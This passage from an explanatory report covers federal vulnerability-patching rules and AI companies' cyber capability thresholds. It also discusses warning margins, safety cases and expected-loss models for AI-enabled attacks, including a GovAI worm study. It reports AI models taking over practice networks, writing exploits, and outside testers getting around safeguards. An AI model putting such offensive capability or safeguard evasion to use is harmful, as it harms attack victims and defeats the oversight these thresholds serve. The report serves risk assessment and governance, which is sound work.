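| BOD 26-04 (four questions) | 3 days | 14 days |

The newest rule puts A first, even though B's expected loss is 20 times as large, because the rule's only input for likelihood is the KEV catalogue. A flaw that attackers will probably never use gets the same value, "not in KEV", as one they will use tomorrow.

There is a case for this caution. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) warns that AI may shorten the time between the release of a patch and the first attack. If attackers can start within hours, an agency that waits for evidence of exploitation will sometimes be attacked before it patches. An EPSS score could still help separate flaws like A from those that deserve a three-day deadline.

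AI may also change the answers. Under SSVC's definition, a flaw can count as not automatable because a person would have to adapt the attack to each target. That reason no longer applies if an AI agent can do this work. For an exposed flaw that isn't in the KEV catalogue, changing the answer to "automatable" from "no" to "yes" cuts the deadline from 60 days to 14, or from 14 days to 3. Agencies could face many more short deadlines even if the flaws stay the same.

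### Can agencies meet the new deadlines?

CISA expects the directive to save work overall. At one large agency it studied, only 1% of vulnerabilities had a three-day deadline and 60% could wait for the next system upgrade, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. But Tod Beardsley, who used to run the KEV catalogue, expects frequent three-day deadlines and is "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies can meet them.

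Past performance supports Beardsley's doubts. CyberScoop quotes figures from Verizon, which found that organisations fully fixed only 26% of KEV flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time for a full fix was 43 days. Those figures aren't limited to federal agencies, which have had binding deadlines since 2021, but the median is still far longer than three days.

Agencies also need answers to the directive's four questions. The directive states that CISA publishes three of the answers for every CVE, leaving agencies to determine only exposure. Garrity's *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA’s Accelerated Remediation Timelines* puts the actual coverage at 45.8% of CVEs in June. Garrity's employer, VulnCheck, sells the missing assessments, but the figure points to a real difficulty, because a three-day deadline is of little use if an agency needs a week to work out that it applies.

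Agencies had 180 days to prepare, so the deadlines apply from 7 December 2026. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for government use, chose the same date for its corresponding rules. No results yet show whether the new system prevents more break-ins than the old ones.

### Cyber thresholds at AI companies

AI companies' thresholds work like the outcomes in SSVC, except that the object is a model and the action is a safeguard. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in the version of April 2025, defines two levels for cybersecurity:

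| Level | What the model can do | What OpenAI must do |
|---|---|---|
| High | Remove bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the search for useful vulnerabilities and their exploitation | Have sufficient safeguards in place before release |
| Critical | Without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-defended critical systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal | Have sufficient safeguards during development as well |

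Under that framework, OpenAI first runs automated tests, then investigates more deeply where needed. An internal advisory group reviews the evidence and recommends a level, and the company's leadership decides.

In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model that OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity. OpenAI said it had no definitive proof that the model could automate attacks from start to finish, but it applied the safeguards, including automated monitoring and a scheme that gives vetted security professionals access to more advanced uses.

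Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, calls its thresholds critical capability levels. A model reaches the cyber level if it gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. Google DeepMind then applies stronger security to the model and reviews the case for its safety before releasing it.

The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had formal thresholds for help with weapons of mass destruction and for automated AI research, but none for cyber operations, which it listed as an ability that needed further investigation and might call for restricted access.

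OpenAI's levels describe what a model can do, so an evaluator can test them fairly directly. Google DeepMind's level refers to expected harm, which also depends on how many attackers use the model and what other tools they have. Expected harm is closer to what the company wants to prevent, but testing the model is not enough to establish it.

OpenAI's wording brings back a familiar problem too, because "all severity levels" relies on somebody's ratings of the flaws.

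### A sharp line on uncertain evidence

The thresholds avoid the main error in using CVSS because each level, such as "High", comes with a required action. But they share a weakness with severity cut-offs, since a model just below the line may get much weaker safeguards than one just above it, even if the test results don't reliably distinguish the two.

The evidence is also less certain than in SSVC. Anyone can look up whether a flaw is in the KEV catalogue, but evaluators have to judge whether a target is "reasonably hardened". For example, OpenAI's two Astra models took over AISI's Zero Energy practice network. One evaluator could count this as an attack on a hardened target, while another could object that no security team was watching. Repeating the test wouldn't settle their disagreement about what "reasonably hardened" means.

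What the definitions cover can also change. OpenAI's High level refers to "existing" bottlenecks, so it depends, as a CJS level does, on what attackers can already do with other tools.

The federal agencies that have to fix the flaws in the KEV catalogue don't choose which ones CISA lists. But an AI company writes its own threshold, runs most of the tests, decides whether the model has reached the threshold, and pays for the safeguards if it has. When the evidence is unclear, the company has a commercial reason to decide that the model hasn't reached the threshold.

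### Early-warning margins

One answer is to act at a score below the level considered dangerous. Suppose a company considers a model dangerous if its true success rate on a set of hacking tasks is 60% or more. Suppose also that test results vary around the true rate with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. A model with a true rate of 62% would score below 60% about 34% of the time. If the company set an alert at 50%, it would miss that model less than 1% of the time.

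The drawback is false alarms. A model with a true rate of 52%, which is below the danger line, would trigger the alert about two times in three. This is acceptable if an alert leads to more careful testing, but a serious problem if it delays a release.

Google DeepMind uses alerts of this kind. In 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for its cyber level but not the level itself, and the company began preparing a response.

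A margin also has to cover the time between tests. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, called for new tests whenever the effective computing power behind a model had grown fourfold. Anthropic aimed for a safety buffer of sixfold growth between the warning sign and the danger level, so that a model that narrowly passed one test would still be short of the danger level at the next. This method assumes that abilities grow predictably with computing power, but a better harness can suddenly break that assumption, as Booz Allen's result with Claude Sonnet suggests.

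### Precautionary classification

A company can also apply the safeguards when it can't rule out that a model has reached a threshold. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.3-Codex, and Anthropic did it for its weapons threshold with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Similarly, under SSVC's defaults, an organisation that doesn't know its exposure has to assume the worst.

This reverses the burden of proof. Uncertainty leads to more protection, and the company has to produce evidence if it wants less. This approach is suitable when better models arrive faster than evaluators can build harder tests.

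But then a reader who sees two models at High can't tell whether OpenAI measured the ability in both, or measured it in one and couldn't rule it out in the other. The safeguards also have drawbacks, as the new filter on Claude Fable 5 showed. Companies could make the label clearer by publishing two entries for each model, one for the finding ("reached", "not reached" or "can't rule out") and one for the safeguards they applied.

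### Safety cases

A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. British regulators have long required them from nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms. For an AI model, the argument might run as follows:

1. With the best harness available to the testers, the model can take over a poorly defended network but not a closely monitored one.
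2. The safeguards block nearly all attempts to use it for such attacks, and outside testers needed several weeks to get around them.
3. The company can detect and close a new jailbreak within days.
4. The remaining increase in attacks is therefore small enough to accept.

A reviewer can challenge any of these steps. If the outside testers had needed only an afternoon, the second step and the conclusion would both fail, whatever the model scored on a benchmark. A safety case also covers one release in one setting. The same model might be safe enough for 50 vetted companies but not for the general public, and a single capability level can't represent that difference.

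In the fourth step of a safety case, somebody still has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Safety cases are also easy to write persuasively, especially for a company that wants to release the model. The SSVC pilot offers a way to check them. A company could give the same safety case to several reviewers who had no part in writing it, ask each one separately, before they discuss it, whether to release the model, and publish how many said yes.

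## Estimating expected harm from AI cyber capabilities

The last step of a safety case argues that a model would cause only a small increase in attacks. To make that argument, a company needs an estimate of the harm, which tests of the model can't supply on their own. A success rate on hacking tasks doesn't show how many criminals would use the model, whom they would attack or what the victims would lose.

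### From a capability score to a loss

Researchers who estimate this harm usually multiply four factors:

Expected loss per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × loss per successful attack

The victims' defences affect the probability of success. A hacking benchmark is most relevant to that probability, but AI can change all four factors. It might let new people attack, let each attacker try more often, or help attackers find richer victims.

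The table gives invented figures for ransomware attacks on small companies before attackers use AI. Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

| Factor | Low | Best guess | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 50 | 100 | 200 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| Probability of success | 2.5% | 5% | 10% |
| Loss per successful attack | $100,000 | $200,000 | $400,000 |
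| Expected loss per year | $1.25 million | $20 million | $320 million |

Each factor could be as low as half its estimate or as high as double, so the highest total is 256 times the lowest. The four errors are unlikely to all be in the same direction. If they are independent, and each range has a 90% chance of containing the true value, the 90% range for the total is roughly $5 million to $80 million. It would be wider if one mistake affected several factors, for example if the estimator overrated criminals in general.

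Now suppose AI raises the number of attempts from 20 to 30 and the probability of success from 5% to 8%. The best guess rises from $20 million to $48 million, so AI adds $28 million a year. The ratio of the two totals, 2.4, doesn't depend on the number of attackers or the loss per attack. An estimator can therefore be more confident about the ratio than about the dollar amounts, but a company needs the dollar amounts to decide how much to spend on safeguards.

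### Which stages of an attack does AI make cheaper?

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) was an early attempt to connect test results to attackers' behaviour by looking at costs. It argued that the main danger was a collapse in the cost of attack stages that used to take rare skills or months of work.

Suppose an attack costs $100,000, of which $80,000 goes to developing an exploit, and has a 10% chance of earning $500,000. The expected revenue is $50,000, so a criminal who wants a profit won't try it. If AI makes exploit development 90% cheaper, the total cost falls to $28,000 and the attack becomes worthwhile. If AI instead makes everything else 90% cheaper, the attack still costs $82,000 and loses money on average.

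The Google DeepMind team worked in four stages:

1. They chose seven common types of attack, such as phishing and denial of service, drawing on Google's incident records and more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks.
2. They looked for the costliest stages of each type, using data on past break-ins and experts' estimates.
3. They selected tests of those stages, including 50 challenges from Irregular, which was then called Pattern Labs.
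4. They ran a model on the tests to judge how far it could reduce attackers' costs.

They compared their set of attacks to the basket of goods that statisticians use to measure inflation. An evaluator could estimate the cost of the same attacks again whenever a better model came out.

In *Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI*, Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa (2025) tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 challenges. It solved 11, including only one of the 12 hard ones. They concluded that AI mainly made attackers faster and let them work at a larger scale. Models that take over whole practice networks have since made that result obsolete, but the method could still be useful. Using it, they also found that evaluators often overlooked how attackers stay hidden and keep their access, although AI could help a lot with both.

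The team still reported its main result as a count of solved challenges rather than a change in price. Even a good price index would leave out victims' losses.

### Turning benchmark results into probabilities

The non-profit SaferAI has tried to estimate what a benchmark result would mean for a real attack by asking experts. Its pilot study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos et al., 2025), described a crime group that sends targeted emails to a large company and then has to create and install malicious software. The researchers told the experts that without AI the group would succeed at the software step 25% of the time, a figure from professional forecasters in another study.

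The experts then saw five tasks from Cybench, the set of competition tasks with known first solve times. The fastest human team took 7 minutes to solve the easiest and 330 minutes to solve the hardest. For each task, the experts estimated the group's chance of success if that was the hardest task its AI model could solve.

| AI model available to the group | Estimated chance of success |
|---|---|
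| None | 25% |
| Models available at the time | 30% to 35% |
| A model that solves all of Cybench | 40% to 65% |

Only seven experts answered every question, and the researchers excluded two people who had misunderstood what they were estimating. The best models now solve nearly all of Cybench, so by these estimates, attackers who can use them are already in the last row. The estimates can't show what an even better model would add.

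A larger SaferAI study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), covered all four factors for nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by leading states. It divided each attack into steps from the ATT&CK catalogue and multiplied the steps' probabilities of success. Small gains at every step can therefore raise an attack's chance of success more than a large gain at one step. For example, an attack with five steps that each succeed 60% of the time succeeds about 8% of the time. Raising one step to 90% brings this to 12%, while raising all five to 70% brings it to 17%.

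They obtained the numbers as follows:

1. They estimated each factor without AI from published data on past attacks, and a security expert reviewed the results.
2. They chose two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. The second consists of 40 real vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people to report flaws.
3. Nine experts estimated the factors at five levels of benchmark performance. For each one they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence in that range. They then discussed their answers and revised them.
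4. A computer picked an expert at random, drew a value for each factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplied the values. Repeating this many times, a method called Monte Carlo simulation, gave a range of yearly losses.

The human experts covered only one of the nine attacks, ransomware against small companies, because it alone required 50 estimates from each of them. For the others, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five experts. On the ransomware attack, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The increase in total risk based on the human estimates was in some cases more than ten times as large as the increase based on the simulated ones.

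The results suggest that the best AI of late 2025 raised expected losses for seven of the nine attacks. They fell for espionage and for ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools might get in skilled attackers' way, but part of the fall probably comes from the arithmetic. For quantities, the study calculated the mean from the lowest value *a*, the most likely value *m* and the highest value *b*:

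Mean = (*a* + 4*m* + *b*) / 6

If the lowest, most likely and highest values are 1, 2 and 21, the mean is 5. If a simulated expert lowers only the highest value, to 3, the mean falls to 2. An estimator who only narrows the range can therefore seem to predict that AI will reduce losses. Murray and colleagues observed that the simulated experts narrowed some ranges this way.

The range of possible losses also widened in almost every case as the assumed AI became more capable. The researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact figures. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), treats expert judgement as a substitute for a direct link between capability and risk, which would be better but requires data that no one has.

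### The worm model

A worm is malicious software that spreads from one computer to another by itself. In 2017, the worms WannaCry and NotPetya encrypted files on hundreds of thousands of computers. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, by Halstead and Righetti (2026) of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research non-profit, examines how much AI could add to the risk of such attacks. It estimates that WannaCry caused about $1 billion in damage and NotPetya about $10 billion, and that a worse version of either could have cost about $100 billion.

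Both worms used exploits that the US National Security Agency had developed and a group called the Shadow Brokers had leaked. Halstead and Righetti call such exploits "elite", meaning that they work without any action by the victim, let the attacker run code remotely, give at least administrator control, and affect more than 10 million systems. They judge that developing an elite exploit is much harder than the rest of the work of making a worm.

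In their AI scenario, a study finds that AI enables 25% of moderately skilled solo hackers to develop elite exploits with three months of full-time work. They assume that anyone can download the AI model and that it has no safeguards. The calculation has six steps:

1. Divide attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to the most capable states.
2. Estimate each class's capability, which is the probability that its members could launch a destructive worm within a year.
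3. Estimate its willingness, which is the probability that at least one member would do so if able.
4. Multiply the two to get the probability of an attack from that class.
5. Combine the classes into the probability of at least one attack, as LEV does for successive 30-day periods. For two classes with probabilities of 10% and 20%, this gives 28%.
6. Multiply by the damage, which they set at $1 billion to $150 billion.

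They do this with and without the AI scenario and take the difference. The result covers only the year's first major worm, because that attack could lead defenders to improve their security or other attackers to copy it.

The estimates of willingness relied partly on history. Of 17 major worm attacks in the data, 13 happened between 1999 and 2004, when amateurs could still launch them. The estimates also drew on a two-round survey of security experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. Thirteen superforecasters took part in each round, but the number of experts fell from eight to four. The table shows the median estimates of willingness.

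| Class | Estimated number | Halstead and Righetti | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyists | About 1 million | 99% | 90% | 99% |
| Solo professional hackers | 10,000 to 100,000 | 85% | 85% | 99% |
| Organised groups | 100 to 1,000 | 4% | 60% | 90% |
| Some leading cyber states, such as North Korea | 10 to 50 | 4% | 57% | 18% |
| The most capable states | About 5 | 3% | 35% | 5% |

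Everyone expected some solo hacker to be willing, so the risk from solo hackers depends mainly on capability. For organised groups, the estimates of willingness ranged from 4% to 90%. Halstead and Righetti's figure is low because crime groups have avoided attacks big enough to attract serious police attention.

In the AI scenario, the model adds roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year to the expected damage from the first major worm. The 90% ranges span a factor of 10 to 100. The damage figure alone spans a factor of 150, so it probably accounts for much of their width.

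Respondents also estimated the risk directly, without using the model:

| Median estimate for 2026 | No further AI progress | AI scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage, experts | About 12% | 41% |
| The same, superforecasters | About 5% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all destructive worms, experts | $15 billion | $67 billion |
| The same, superforecasters | $10 billion | $33 billion |

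Halstead and Righetti consider the $10 billion and $15 billion figures implausible, because the record since 2009 suggests about $1 billion a year. Very unlikely disasters explain part of the gap. The median superforecaster gave a 0.1% chance of damage between $1 trillion and $10 trillion, which by itself adds $1 billion to $10 billion to the expected damage. Few people can tell a 0.1% chance from a 0.01% one, but choosing one over the other can change the expected damage by billions of dollars.

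The model also handles the number of attackers awkwardly. It treats everyone in a class as equally capable, although in the AI scenario only a quarter of the 10,000 solo professionals can develop an elite exploit. Multiplying that 25% by the 85% chance that at least one person in the class is willing gives a 21% chance of an attack. But a quarter of the class is 2,500 people, and only one of them has to be willing. If each person decides independently, the chance is about 38%. Halstead and Righetti acknowledge that a separate factor for the number of attackers might have been better.

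The main calculation leaves out any benefit to defenders. Halstead and Righetti expect AI to favour attackers for up to about three months after a release, because it can speed up writing exploits and patches more than it speeds up users installing those patches. They are unsure about the longer term. They also leave out worms that adapt as they spread. Fortune's *A new AI powered computer worm could prove to be the stuff of cybersecurity nightmares* (2026) describes a worm whose "brain" is an AI agent, so it can look for any flaw in a target instead of relying on a single known flaw.

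The median expert in the survey did not expect AI to reach the scenario's level until the early 2030s. But Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026, and Halstead and Righetti now find it hard to rule out that an unrestricted model of that standard would qualify. Mythos's attack on the FreeBSD operating system fell short of an elite exploit only because too few computers run FreeBSD.

### Could AI cyber risk have its own EPSS?

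All these estimates depend on expert judgement, whereas EPSS learns from recorded attacks. The argument for building an equivalent for AI needs four premises:

1. Forecasters can define the event clearly enough to check whether it happened.
2. The event happens often enough for a computer model to learn from past cases.
3. Investigators can tell whether the attackers used AI.
4. The link between AI capabilities and attacks stays stable long enough for past cases to predict future ones.

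The first premise is true of narrow events, such as the detected attempts that EPSS predicts, but doubtful for the events people worry about most. One dataset lists $65 billion in damage from the SoBig worm and $67 billion from MyDoom, figures that Halstead and Righetti consider far too high. If researchers can't agree on the cost of attacks from 2003 and 2004, they may not agree on whether a future attack caused more than $10 billion in damage.

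The second premise fails for disasters. EPSS is trained on millions of records, but only two destructive worms have caused at least $1 billion in damage since 2009. Two attacks in 16 years are statistically compatible with a true average anywhere from one every 66 years to about one every two years. Common crimes such as ransomware provide more cases, but criminals rarely report their failures and many victims don't disclose attacks. Google's 12,000 records and Anthropic's 832 banned accounts document attempts to misuse AI, but most such records don't include what happened to the victim.

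The third premise is also weak. An AI company can see a user's prompts but usually not the break-in that follows, and the victim can't see who or what wrote the exploit. When attackers run an open-weight model on their own computers, the developer has no record of it. Missing cases can also distort the data that do exist. Shaffer and Voicu give the example of a defence that stops the 70% of attacks it detects and misses the rest. Judged by its own logs, it would seem almost 100% effective. An AI company would overestimate its safeguards in the same way if it measured them only against the misuse it had noticed.

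AI cyber capabilities are also not stable. AISI estimated in February 2026 that AI time horizons for hacking were growing nearly sixfold a year, so a forecasting model trained on last year's attacks would have learned from much weaker AI. Change can also be sudden. Claude Opus 4.6 produced working exploits for a set of Firefox flaws twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos later did so 181 times. Criminals change their methods too, and Murray and colleagues note that the ransomware group Cl0p now often steals data without encrypting it. EPSS copes with change by retraining on new attacks, which is possible only when there are many.

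A full equivalent of EPSS for harm from AI is therefore not yet possible, but a narrower version could avoid the third premise. Evaluators could give each newly published flaw to several AI models, record whether any of them wrote a working exploit, and add the result to EPSS as another input. EPSS's developers could then check whether flaws that AI can exploit attract more attacks, without knowing which attackers used AI. This would work only while models failed on a substantial share of flaws, but in one test that Halstead and Righetti cite, Mythos produced exploits for 18 of 21 recent flaws in the core of Windows.

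### False precision and honest labels

Without such data, some people would prefer a label such as "serious but poorly understood" to a dollar figure. They argue that readers remember "$67 billion" but forget that it is the median of a few experts' answers about an imaginary scenario. People may then use the figure in budgets and laws it was never intended for, as they did with CVSS scores. They would be less tempted to multiply a label. Halstead and Righetti accept that people can put too much weight on numerical estimates.

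The usual reply is that decisions imply probabilities anyway. Suppose delaying a release would cost a company $50 million but make a worm that causes $10 billion in damage less likely. If the company cares only about expected losses, including other people's, and decides against the delay, it must believe that the delay would lower the worm's probability by less than half a percentage point. The decision implies this belief even if the company only calls the risk "moderate". Some rules already require a judgement in dollars. For example, California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, uses a threshold of $1 billion in economic harm.

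Shaffer and Voicu add an argument from the risk analysts Hubbard and Seiersen, who treat any observation that reduces uncertainty as a measurement. On this view, a calibrated estimate is a measurement even if nobody can count the thing directly. But the AI estimates lack calibration. Nobody can score the worm survey's answers about the AI scenario unless the scenario comes true, and the respondents knew that.

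The reply shows that decision-makers can't avoid judging probabilities, but it doesn't show that any particular estimate is good. It also doesn't require a precise estimate. In the example of the delayed release, the company can first calculate the break-even reduction, which is half a percentage point, and then needs to ask experts only whether they expect the actual reduction to be larger or smaller.

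GovAI's wide range is precise enough for some decisions. Suppose a safeguard would remove a tenth of the $1 billion to $10 billion that AI might add to expected worm damage each year. It would save $100 million to $1 billion a year, so at $50 million a year it would be worth buying even at the low end of the range. At $500 million a year, whether it was worth buying would depend on where in the range the true figure lies, and the company would need better evidence before relying on the estimate.
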